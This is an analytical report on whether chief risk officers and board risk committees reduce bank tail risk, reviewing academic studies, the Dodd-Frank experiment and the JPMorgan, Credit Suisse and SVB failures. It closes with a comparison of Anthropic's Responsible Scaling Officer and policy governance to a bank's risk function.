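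The comparison within banks is also fragile. Ellul and Yerramilli recalculated the index weights every year so that no score would depend on later information. As a result, a bank's score can change even when nothing at the bank has changed, because other banks' arrangements have shifted the weights. *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) repeated the analysis with constant weights, and the estimate within banks fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Much the same happened when they added a seventh item to the index, on whether a bank's internal risk committee reported to the board.

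The main paper describes the results with these alternative indexes as "qualitatively similar". That is fair for the comparisons between banks, which remained significant, and for the crisis years, but it overstates the similarity for the comparison within banks, the one that addresses lasting differences in culture.

### An attempt to isolate cause and effect

The paper also uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a bank's tail risk only by changing its risk function. Banks are divided into ten groups by size in 1998. For each bank, the instrument is the average change in RMI between 1998 and 2000 among the other banks in its group. If banks copy their peers, a bank whose peers strengthened their risk functions would probably have strengthened its own, whatever its attitude to risk.

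Ellul and Yerramilli first predicted each bank's later RMI from its peers' earlier changes, then checked whether banks with a higher predicted RMI had lower tail risk. Those banks did, both in the crisis and over 2001–2010, but the results were significant only at the 10% level. If risk functions had no effect, chance would produce results this strong about 7% or 8% of the time.

The authors defend the instrument by arguing that it measures what other banks did, and that events in Russia had little to do with the American housing market a decade later. But besides copying one another's risk departments, banks of similar size face similar supervisors and enter similar businesses. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which loosened the limits on what banks could do, passed in 1999, in the middle of the period. If it led mid-sized banks to expand their risk departments and also to change their investments,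 the instrument would reflect both changes.

Bank size is a further difficulty. The instrument takes similar values for all banks in a group, so it distinguishes mainly between banks of different sizes, and the largest banks had unusually high tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for size with a curve, but if the true relationship has another shape, some of the effect of size will look like an effect of the risk function. The peers' changes also predict RMI only moderately well. In the test for 2001–2010, the usual measure of predictive strength was 9.24, just above their minimum of 8.96 for a reliable result. A law that forced some banks to change their risk functions and left similar ones alone would make a better instrument, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later came close to providing one.

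Another test adjusted for each bank's tail risk in the previous two years and used older data to predict its current RMI. The estimated effect was more than ten times as large as in the basic comparison across banks. Taken literally, it implies that raising RMI by one standard deviation would cut average tail risk by more than half. A standard check of the instruments returned a p-value of 1.000. Although that is a pass, a value so high is often a sign that the analysis uses too many instruments for the check to detect a problem.

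The table shows each estimate as the fall in the loss on an average bad day for each full point of RMI. A full point is a very large change, nearly the gap between Corus and Wells Fargo. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least roughly twice its standard error.

| Comparison | Fall in loss per RMI point (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Across banks, 1995–2010 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
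| Within each bank | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Within each bank, constant index weights | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Within each bank, item on committee reporting added | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Within each bank, ten investment banks added | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Instrument based on similar-sized banks, 2001–2010 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted for past tail risk | 9.7 | 1.4 |

Every estimate favours strong risk functions, which would be surprising if the true effect were zero and no other factor influenced the results. But the seven tests use much the same banks and the same index, so they are far from independent. A cautious culture that changed with the chief executive could also bias most of the estimates in the same direction.

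The size of the effect changed a great deal between versions of the study. In their 2010 working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in RMI reduced tail risk by 1.5 percentage points from an average of 2.5%, a fall of 60%. In the main results of the later version, the fall was at most 13.2%. The earlier analysis covered 2000–2008, used an index of five items, and measured a bank's losses on the stock market's worst days instead of the bank's own worst days. These choices are all defensible, so no particular percentage deserves much weight, but both versions found lower tail risk at banks with a higher RMI.

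### What did the stronger risk functions do?

If risk functions protected banks in the crisis, we would expect banks with strong ones to have bought fewer of the securities that caused it. Consistent with this, the 2010 working paper reported that banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities without government backing during the crisis and traded fewer derivatives.

Neither finding held in the later version. Ellul and Yerramilli first adjusted for bank size by assuming a straight-line relationship, and RMI was still weakly linked to mortgage securities. But the very largest banks held far more of these securities than a straight line would predict. Allowing for a curve cut the estimate by more than half, and it was no longer significant. With the same adjustment, RMI had no significant link to derivatives trading either.

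That leaves the study without the most natural explanation for its result on tail risk. It doesn't refute the result, which was obtained with the more flexible adjustment for size. A risk function could also have reduced losses through hedges, better funding or an earlier sale, none of which the holdings data would show clearly. But these data give no direct sign that strong risk functions kept banks away from the securities that caused UBS's heavy losses.

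The evidence on ordinary lending is better. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had a smaller share of bad loans during it. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2009), who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders with relatively powerful risk managers. Keys and colleagues measured power by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Defaults are a more direct outcome than share prices, because a risk manager can refuse a loan or demand better paperwork but can't control what investors think of the bank. The problem of cautious cultures remains, however, since a lender that cares about the quality of its loans may also pay its risk manager more. It is also not entirely clear whose power the study measured, because Ellul and Yerramilli elsewhere describe it as the power of the chief financial officer.

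Banks with strong risk functions were also more profitable. Over 1995–2010, an RMI one standard deviation higher was associated with a return on assets about 16% above the average. The link was strongest in the crisis, as one would expect if the risk function had prevented bad loans, but a weaker link also existed in normal years. This is reassuring about the cost of a risk department, but it also suggests that a high score may partly reflect good management in general. To try to rule this out, the study adjusted for each bank's past share returns, which are a rather crude measure of how well a bank is run.

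Investors seem to have rewarded stronger risk functions only once the crisis had begun. Banks with higher scores had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but there was no reliable difference in other years. This fits the argument of Kashyap and colleagues that a risk function is hardest to defend in good times, since a CRO who asked for a larger staff in 2005 could not have pointed to better share returns.

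### Which parts of the risk function mattered?

Simply having a CRO cannot explain which banks did well in the crisis, because 96% of the banks in the sample had a CRO or equivalent in 2006 and all of them did by 2008, up from 40% in 1994. Almost all the difference in banks' scores before the crisis therefore came from the CRO's rank and pay and from the board's risk committee. In 2006 the CRO was an executive officer at 57% of the banks and among the five highest-paid executives at 30%.

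Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with two measures to see whether the CRO or the risk committee mattered more. One was the CRO's relative pay, and the other was the quality of board oversight, which averages the two items on the risk committee. In the crisis years, lower tail risk went mainly with better board oversight. Over 1995–2010, it went with higher CRO pay, and board oversight made no difference. Neither measure was significant when they compared each bank with itself over time.

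The failure for board oversight is more informative than the one for CRO pay. For CRO pay, the estimate was almost the same within banks as across them, but its margin of error was about 50% larger, so the data could not settle the question. For board oversight, the estimate was close to zero and fairly precise. Going from a committee with neither quality to one with both would probably have changed the loss on an average bad day by less than 0.7 percentage points in either direction. An effect as large as the study's main one would still fall within that range, but the data show no sign of one.

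The study concludes that the full index captures something that neither part captures alone. This may be right, since a well-paid CRO might need a competent committee to report to, and a committee might need a CRO who can get the facts. But the study does not show that the two work better together, because it did not test whether CRO pay mattered more at banks with good committees. A board that wanted to reduce tail risk could not tell from these results whether to promote its CRO or recruit a former banker.

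### Does it matter whom the CRO reports to?

None of the RMI's six items records the CRO's reporting line, although Ellul and Yerramilli describe the index as a measure of strength and independence. A bank could get a top score with a highly paid CRO who reports only to the chief executive and can be fired at any time. The index mainly measures standing, which can depend entirely on the chief executive's goodwill.

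In their 2010 working paper, Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether each bank's main internal risk committee, made up of managers rather than directors, reported to the board instead of the chief executive. It did in about 52% of cases. They found no information for more than a quarter of cases and assumed that in those the committee reported to the chief executive. Because of these gaps, they left the item out of their main index and used it only in an alternative version. The item also covers only the committee's reporting line, so it would not show whether the chief risk officer had access to the directors.

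Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether the reporting line of a bank's chief risk officer (CRO) was related to its performance in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, using US banks' share returns and returns on equity in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had significantly better results, which in those years mostly meant smaller losses, than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar features of corporate governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance, and some were associated with worse results.

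This is closer to the question of independence than anything in the RMI, but share returns don't measure tail risk. A share price that slips by 0.15% every trading day loses almost a third of its value in a year without a large fall on any day. Another bank's shares might fall by 8% on each of 13 days and still end the year where they started. Aebi and colleagues would count the first bank as the worse performer, while Ellul and Yerramilli would give the second bank a tail risk more than 50 times as high. In a crisis, the banks with the worst days usually also have the worst years, but a bank could also have had better returns in 2007 and 2008 because its business had little to do with mortgages.

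Banks choose their reporting lines, so the business model channel is a problem here too. Directors who ask to hear from the CRO in person are probably more interested in risk than other directors, and they may have kept the bank out of trouble in other ways. US rules now require a different arrangement, in which the CRO reports to both the board and the chief executive. This might provide most of the benefit of a direct line to the board, or the CRO might learn to clear every report with the chief executive first.

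## Did requiring a chief risk officer make banks safer?

Banks choose their own risk functions, so it is hard to tell whether a strong one reduces losses or is just more common at banks with cautious boards. A legal requirement can help answer this because it changes the risk function at banks whose directors had not chosen to do so. After the financial crisis, the United States imposed such a requirement on its larger banks, which forced some of them to create a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer.

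### What the law requires

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) required the Federal Reserve to make every publicly traded bank holding company with at least $10 billion in assets set up a board risk committee. The committee must deal only with risk, have an independent director as chair and meet at least quarterly, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019). All its members must understand risk management, and at least one must have practical experience of it.

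The Act does not explicitly require a CRO. The Fed added that requirement for companies with at least $50 billion in assets, in rules that it proposed in December 2011 and finalized in March 2014. The rules also required the CRO to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. These companies had until January 2015 to comply, and those with $10 billion to $50 billion had until July 2015 to form a risk committee. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for requiring a committee to $50 billion.

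Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* lists the CRO's duties under the rules, including setting policies for risk oversight, checking that managers keep to risk limits, and managing risk exposures and controls. Managing exposures sounds like first-line work, so the rules leave some doubt about how independent of the business the CRO should be.

The Basel Committee recommended much the same for large banks in other countries in its 2015 principles, but these are binding only where a national supervisor has adopted them.

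### Banks that had to change and banks that did not

Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the Act as a natural experiment, with data on listed US banks for 2005–2015. In their sample, 52 banks had at least $10 billion in assets both when the Act passed and in 2014, when size determined who had to comply. Of these, 38 already had a risk committee in 2010. Of the 23 banks with at least $50 billion, all but four already had a CRO.

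For each measure of risk, the study subtracted the change at banks that already complied from the change at banks that had to start complying. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis or the Act's limits on trading. The study left out the years in which a bank was still preparing to comply. For a bank that formed its committee in 2012, the "before" period ended in 2010 and the "after" period began in 2013.

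The table shows their main estimates in percentage points, adjusted for the banks' size, profits, lending and other features. A positive number means risk at the banks that had to change rose relative to the others. The loss on an average bad day is Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk, and volatility is the standard deviation of daily share returns. The ranges are approximations based on the published t-statistics.

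| New requirement | Loss on an average bad day | 95% range | Volatility | Volatility, leaving out 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk committee | +0.4 | −0.4 to +1.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Committee that met three of the legal requirements | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| CRO | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

Neither estimate for committees differs reliably from zero, but the ranges are wide. The range for committees that met the legal requirements includes a cut of almost a third in the median loss on an average bad day, which was 3.6%. It also includes the 0.6-point reduction that Ellul and Yerramilli associated with a stronger risk function at the same bank.

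Volatility fell by about half both at the four banks that had to appoint a CRO (from 2.5% to 1.3%) and at the 19 banks that already had one (from 3.2% to 1.7%). The result that seems to show that appointing a CRO made banks riskier therefore reflects a fall of fewer percentage points at the four banks. The other 19 had further to fall because the crisis had hit them harder. The apparent effect on volatility disappeared when 2008 and 2009 were left out. The paper does not report the same check for tail risk, but the crisis probably distorts that estimate too. With only four banks in the group, one unusual bank could also change the average a lot.

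A separate test compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion, in the years after the Act passed. Only banks above the line had to form a committee, and the two groups were otherwise much alike. Committees again made no significant difference. But the test had at most 75 yearly observations and could have missed a fall in volatility of roughly half. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion line to repeat the test for CROs.

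Committees did look better on one measure, expected default frequency, which is Moody's estimate of the chance that a company will default within a year. Its median in the sample was about 0.4%, and it fell by 0.22 percentage points more at banks that had to form a committee meeting the legal requirements than at banks that already had one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues write that this effect disappears without the crisis years, but their tables are less clear. With 2008 and 2009 left out, banks that had to form any committee show a relative reduction of 0.24 percentage points, more than three times its standard error. The comparison around the $10 billion line shows no such effect, so this is weak evidence at most.

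The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also finds no evidence that either requirement changed bank risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports extending the data to 2018 and running 120 versions of the analysis. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14% and showed no significant change in 83%. If the requirements had no effect and every version used a 5% test, chance alone would produce significant results in about 2.5% of versions in each direction, which is close to the share that showed reductions. Increases were more common, but the 120 versions reuse the same few banks, so a problem in one comparison can affect many of them.

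### Why a real effect might not show up

The data end in 2018, so the years after the law contain no banking crisis. Suppose each of the 14 banks without a committee faced a 1% chance of disaster every year, and a committee cut this to 0.5%. Over five years, the chance that none of the 14 would suffer a disaster is about 50% without committees (0.99^70) and 70% with them (0.995^70). Researchers who saw five years without a disaster could not tell whether committees reduced the risk. They have to rely on share prices, which reflect the danger only if investors can see it.

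Some of the banks may also have already had the function under another name. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted an executive as a CRO only if the title contained the word "risk", so a chief credit officer did not qualify, regardless of duties. Ellul and Yerramilli used a broader definition, under which every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008. If a bank responded to the law in 2014 by giving its chief credit officer a new title, little else would have changed.

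Alternatively, the appointments may have been real but given the new officers no power. The average number of mentions of "risk" in banks' filings to shareholders rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but the increase was no larger at the banks that had to change than at the others. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Hines and Peters (2015), who studied financial companies that had voluntarily formed risk committees and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues question whether closely supervised banks would be likely to comply in name only. They could test whether someone held the title of CRO, but public filings did not let them judge that person's expertise or reporting line, so their data cannot settle the question.

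A working risk function could also leave average risk unchanged. Some directors may have learned that their bank was taking more risk than they wanted and reduced it, while others may have gained enough confidence in their controls to take more. These changes would cancel out in an average. That could still be a success for shareholders, but not for a government that wanted fewer bank failures.

In its summary, Drexel University's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) suggests that the banks with most to gain from a risk committee or CRO already had one. This seems plausible, and it means the experiment measures only what happened at large banks that waited until the law forced them, which may have had simple businesses or directors who had no use for the advice. It doesn't show what would have happened if a bank with a large trading business had lost its CRO. Some of the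 "forced" banks would probably have appointed a CRO anyway, since CROs have spread well beyond the banks that need one by law. In the 2026 survey reported in Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer*, 54% of banks had a CRO, as did 61% of those with $1 billion to $5 billion in assets.

The evidence is more favorable for board-level risk appetite practices than for the chief risk officer post. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators intervened, finds that these practices are strongly associated with both performance and tail risk, and that banks that adopted them performed significantly better. But boards that choose to adopt such practices differ from boards that don't, a weakness the Dodd-Frank experiment was meant to avoid.

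The experiment is evidence against the belief that legally requiring a committee and a CRO will reliably and visibly make a bank safer. It is much weaker evidence about whether a risk function with real authority reduces the chance of disaster.

### Did chief risk officers encourage risky derivatives?

In 2007, American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* noted that chief risk officers (CROs), almost unknown ten years earlier, had become senior executives just as risk management seemed to be failing across the industry. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue that the two were connected. They studied how banks' use of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) changed as banks appointed CROs.

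Pernell and coauthors studied the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives: credit derivatives, and swaps and options traded privately instead of on an exchange. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and simpler.

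The authors propose two mechanisms. One is the risk managers' professional agenda. During the boom of the 1990s, banks saw less need for people who prevented losses, so risk managers began to present themselves as people who could raise profits. By the time they became CROs, many aimed to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. A bank with this aim regarded unused room under a risk limit as waste, and derivatives offered a way to use it.

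They call the other mechanism organizational licensing. Once a bank has a senior executive for risk, its trading desk managers may feel that someone else is dealing with the problem and watch their own risks less closely. Total vigilance could then fall even if the CRO is competent and cautious, because a trading desk has dozens of people who know its positions, while a CRO may have only a few minutes a week for each desk.

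The best alternative explanation, Ellul and Yerramilli's hedging channel, is that banks may have appointed CROs because they were moving into derivatives. If a bank hired a CRO in 2002 to measure the risks of a new credit derivatives business, its use of derivatives would have risen after the appointment even if the CRO had opposed every trade. The contrast with futures and forwards doesn't rule this out, because a bank entering new markets would also buy mainly the new products.

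According to the American Sociological Association's account on Newswise, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal, gave banks a reason to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO). But the Act applied to all listed banks, and only some appointed a CRO, so a bank's choice could still reflect its plans. Research outside banking supports this possibility. *CROs mean more debt, says study* reports that Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg analysed 26 US companies that had announced CRO appointments. Their results suggest that a new CRO may be a sign of weakness, since a company with growing debts has more need of one.

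Derivatives holdings are also a poor measure of risk. A bank that sells $100 million of protection against a default and buys the same protection from another firm reports $200 million of contracts, but it would lose little in a default as long as that firm pays. A bank that sells $100 million of protection and buys none reports half as much but could lose the full $100 million.

The Dodd-Frank experiment partly tests the theory because derivatives trading is one of its measures. The estimate for the four banks that had to appoint a CRO is positive, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be a large fall or a much larger rise. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between a strong risk function and derivatives trading once they adjusted properly for bank size. Evidence from Canada also casts doubt on a general effect. Pernell points out that many Canadian banks appointed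 CROs before the crisis too, but had far less trouble with derivatives. She asks whether Canadian CROs had a different agenda or whether their chief executives and investors restrained them.

The claim that CROs caused the growth in risky derivatives is therefore unproven. The account of what CROs were trying to do is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on their acting in bad faith or being incompetent. A risk officer who sees the job as helping the bank earn more per unit of risk will accept a tail risk whenever the return seems high enough, and for rare events that judgment rests on a guess about the odds.

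### JPMorgan: more than 330 breaches

JPMorgan Chase had a CRO and a board risk committee before any US law required them. It still lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives in its Chief Investment Office, a unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the traders tripled the portfolio's net size from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. The unit breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April.

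One of these was a limit on value at risk. When the unit exceeded it in January, the bank's CRO and chief executive approved a temporary increase. Within days the unit switched to a new model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million.

JPMorgan's own management task force (2013) later found an error in the spreadsheets behind the new model. One calculation should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. The error halved every measured movement and made the market look less volatile than it was. The task force also found that the bank had set no separate limits for this portfolio, and that the unit's risk committee rarely met in 2011 and had no regular members from elsewhere in the bank.

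JPMorgan had little trouble detecting that something was unusual, since its systems recorded one breach after another, but no one close to the traders treated a breach as a reason to stop. The loss did not endanger the bank, which earned about $21 billion that year. The case therefore shows how controls can fail, but not that the bank would have responded the same way to a larger danger, because senior executives might have looked harder at a position that threatened the bank's survival.

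### Credit Suisse: a warning that stayed inside the risk function

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm, collapsed. Archegos had used swaps, under which the bank passed on the gains and losses of certain shares in return for a fee. Archegos deposited margin to cover possible losses, but for much of the portfolio this was only 7.5% of the shares' value. If the bank held $100 million of shares on those terms and they fell by 30%, the margin would cover $7.5 million, and the bank would lose the other $22.5 million if the client could not pay.

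The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a special committee of Credit Suisse's board and published its report in July 2021. The bank's systems showed the danger well before the collapse. In 2020 its estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted reached more than ten times the $20 million limit. Risk staff raised the breaches, and a committee that oversaw the bank's exposures to its clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again on 8 March 2021. The committee wanted Archegos to accept margins that would rise with the risk, but the bank let Archegos put off the discussions. Between 11 and 19 March, while higher margins were still under discussion, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion because the shares Archegos had bet on had risen.

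Paul, Weiss found no fraud. It concluded that the people responsible had failed to act on what the controls showed them, rather than that controls were missing, and that the bank's top executives did not learn of the matter until Archegos was collapsing. A CRO who reports to the board cannot warn it about a problem that the CRO has not heard about. Archegos brought the bank less than $20 million of revenue in 2020, so firmly refusing to take the risk would have cost the bank very little.

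The bank's board hired the law firm that wrote the report, which is some reason for caution about whom it clears of blame. The evidence that the bank had known about the danger for months is more credible, because a bank that wanted to look good would be unlikely to publish it.

### Silicon Valley Bank: an empty post

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its parent company had more than $200 billion in assets and US rules required it to have a chief risk officer (CRO). The post was vacant for about eight months of 2022. The rules require a company to appoint a CRO but set no deadline for replacing one who leaves. Banking Dive quotes James Lam, a former chair of the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, who thinks the bank lacked a strong, independent CRO.

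Silicon Valley Bank's CRO vacancy explains less of its failure than it seems to, because the bank had a CRO when it bought the bonds that later lost value. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year, $100 million bond that pays 1.6% a year is worth only about $81 million once new bonds pay 4%. By the end of 2022, the bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it planned to keep, compared with about $16 billion of shareholders' equity. A new CRO in the summer of 2022 could have pressed for hedges or fresh capital, but could not have undone the purchases.

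The Fed's review also found that the bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there. The change had little support in the data, but it reduced the modelled risk and brought the bank back within its limit. Ten years earlier, JPMorgan's unit had responded to a breach in much the same way. A risk function has to control the models, or at least be able to block changes to them, because otherwise the business can meet any limit by changing how it measures risk.

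According to the bank's proxy statement, the board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, which would have earned the bank a point for frequent meetings in Ellul and Yerramilli's index. Supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank when it failed, and the Fed admits in the review that they did not make the bank fix problems quickly enough. This admission is more credible than most because it goes against the Fed's own interest, though the Fed also blames looser rules and a change of supervisory approach under earlier leaders.

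Lam tried to give the CRO at E*Trade Bank more protection than US rules do. He wanted the bank to require in writing that the chief executive get the risk committee's approval before hiring or dismissing the CRO or changing the CRO's pay. The same requirement would have protected a CRO at Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank would not have filled the post any faster.

### How risk officers gain influence

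All three banks had people overseeing risk, and at each bank a problem was visible in the numbers before the loss. Anette Mikes, a management scholar who did fieldwork inside banks, studied why some risk officers affect decisions and others do not. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time* (2008), she found that CROs who wanted to be partners to the business had different ideas of what that meant. Some sought an influential expert voice in important decisions, a role she calls strategic advisor. Others became strategic controllers, who build risk into the bank's formal system for judging performance.

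A CRO who acts as a strategic controller might charge each desk for the risk it takes, which UBS had barely done with its mortgage traders before the crisis. This method works every day without the CRO present, but it depends on a credible estimate of the risk. A CRO who acts as a strategic advisor can raise dangers that nobody has measured, but only if executives include the CRO in their meetings and listen.

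Mikes connects these roles with attitudes to measurement. Quantitative enthusiasts trust risk models enough to run the business by them. Quantitative sceptics treat models as one aid among several and rely more on experienced judgement and scenarios of what might go wrong. The sceptics have the better argument on tail risks, because the models are based on little data about them, but the sceptics' influence is more personal and so easier to lose when the chief executive changes. Mikes warns that directors or regulators may assume a bank has one kind of risk function when it has the other.

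Matthew Hall, Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015). The managers' influence depended on their personal connections with decision-makers, and on the reports and other tools they designed and kept revising until the decision-makers used them. Formal position did not explain it well. A law requiring a reporting line therefore does not ensure that a chief executive will find the risk manager's reports useful.

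These studies show how risk officers gain influence, but they do not measure whether the banks lost less as a result. Risk officers may even gain influence by being less cautious. The easiest way for a risk officer to become popular with traders is to help them do more business, and Pernell, Jung and Dobbin think American CROs did something close to this before 2008.

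## Who oversees catastrophic risk at frontier AI developers now?

Among frontier AI developers, Anthropic has the post most like a bank's chief risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must approve decisions to train or release models that could be dangerous. OpenAI relies more on directors, since a committee of its parent foundation's board can halt a release. At both companies, though, the chief executive makes or shares in the decision, and the directors intervene mainly if they object.

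### Anthropic: the chief executive and one officer decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, in effect since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released and internal models that pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports.

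Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and the criticisms go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether Anthropic's plans to train or release models can go ahead. They then share the decision, the report and the criticisms with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints a majority of the directors.

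The directors therefore usually hear about a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. They receive the internal criticisms, which is more than UBS's directors got before the crisis. But a director who disagreed would have to get the decision reversed, when customers might already be using the model.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add to that from competitors' models. Suppose a rival's model already gives attackers a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and an equally capable Anthropic model would raise this to 1.1%. On its own, Anthropic's model would carry a 1% risk, but its marginal risk is only 0.1 percentage points. Any one company can reasonably argue this way, but if they all do, each can justify its own model by pointing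 to the others, so it makes sense to involve the directors. However, the RSO also decides how to interpret the policy, and could presumably conclude that the case relies too little on marginal risk to need the directors' approval.

The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, reviews major contracts, makes sure safety work has enough resources, and receives reports of possible violations. Few bank CROs have this much formal power. Both the chief executive and the RSO must approve a Risk Report, so either could apparently block one, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

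The same person thus helps write the rules, interprets them and investigates whether anyone has broken them. Anthropic has added some checks. Staff can report a violation to at least one executive who does not work for the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's own conduct also goes to a director. The board gets a quarterly summary of all such reports and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. At least 200 employees must be able to read each Risk Report without redactions, whereas until July all staff with regular clearance could.

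About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This resembles internal audit, but the reviewer does not judge the substance. For example, the reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the RSO had approved a report, but not whether they were right to approve it.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

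One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the research nonprofit METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI tools in its own research. This finding does not by itself show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy has further conditions, including that progress seems likely to accelerate even more. Anthropic itself determines whether its models have crossed the threshold, and therefore whether it must undergo an outside review.

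METR's finding also affects how often the board needs information. If progress has doubled in speed, as much happens in the six months a board waits for a Risk Report as used to happen in a year. However, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

### How Anthropic has changed its own limits

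Lehman raised its risk limits after breaching them, and JPMorgan's investment unit switched to a model that produced lower risk estimates. Anthropic has done something similar on a much smaller scale. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026), and the October 2024 entry lists several ways the company fell short during the first year. It finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months.

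Anthropic said the short deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality evaluations. This is plausible, and a three-day delay is short. The company also disclosed the lapse, which Lehman's managers might not have done. Still, Anthropic itself judged that all its lapses posed minimal risk, and then relaxed the rule.

A far more important change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead over competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it has not matched them.

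Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right for the industry as a whole, but the new commitment is a weaker limit on Anthropic itself, because someone at the company has to estimate how far ahead it is before the limit applies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to make that estimate.

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei gave a speech in which he went further than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The board has to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Trust, but nobody has to approve a departure from what Amodei promised in the speech.

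### Who is the Responsible Scaling Officer?

The policy does not name the RSO or say who appoints, pays or can dismiss that person. AI Productivity, a technology website, reported in 2024 that Jared Kaplan was taking over the post from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder of Anthropic. What follows about Kaplan applies only if he still holds the post.

Kaplan is also Anthropic's chief science officer. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), he guides its long-term research and oversees the development of its foundational models with other senior technical leaders. Under the three lines model, this is first-line work. A bank with the same arrangement would have one of the heads of its trading business serving as CRO.

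This arrangement has some advantages. Unlike UBS's risk controllers, who relied on credit ratings, Kaplan can judge the product for himself. He is also a co-founder who has worked with his colleagues for years, and the research on British banks found that risk managers' influence depended more on personal connections than on formal position.

Financial interest is a bigger problem than expertise. Each co-founder owns Anthropic shares worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR. If news of a model delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, a founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $1 billion on paper. The company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to the summary of Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If Kaplan keeps 20% of his shares, his own part of the loss would be $200 million, far more than any bank CRO has at stake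 in a single decision.

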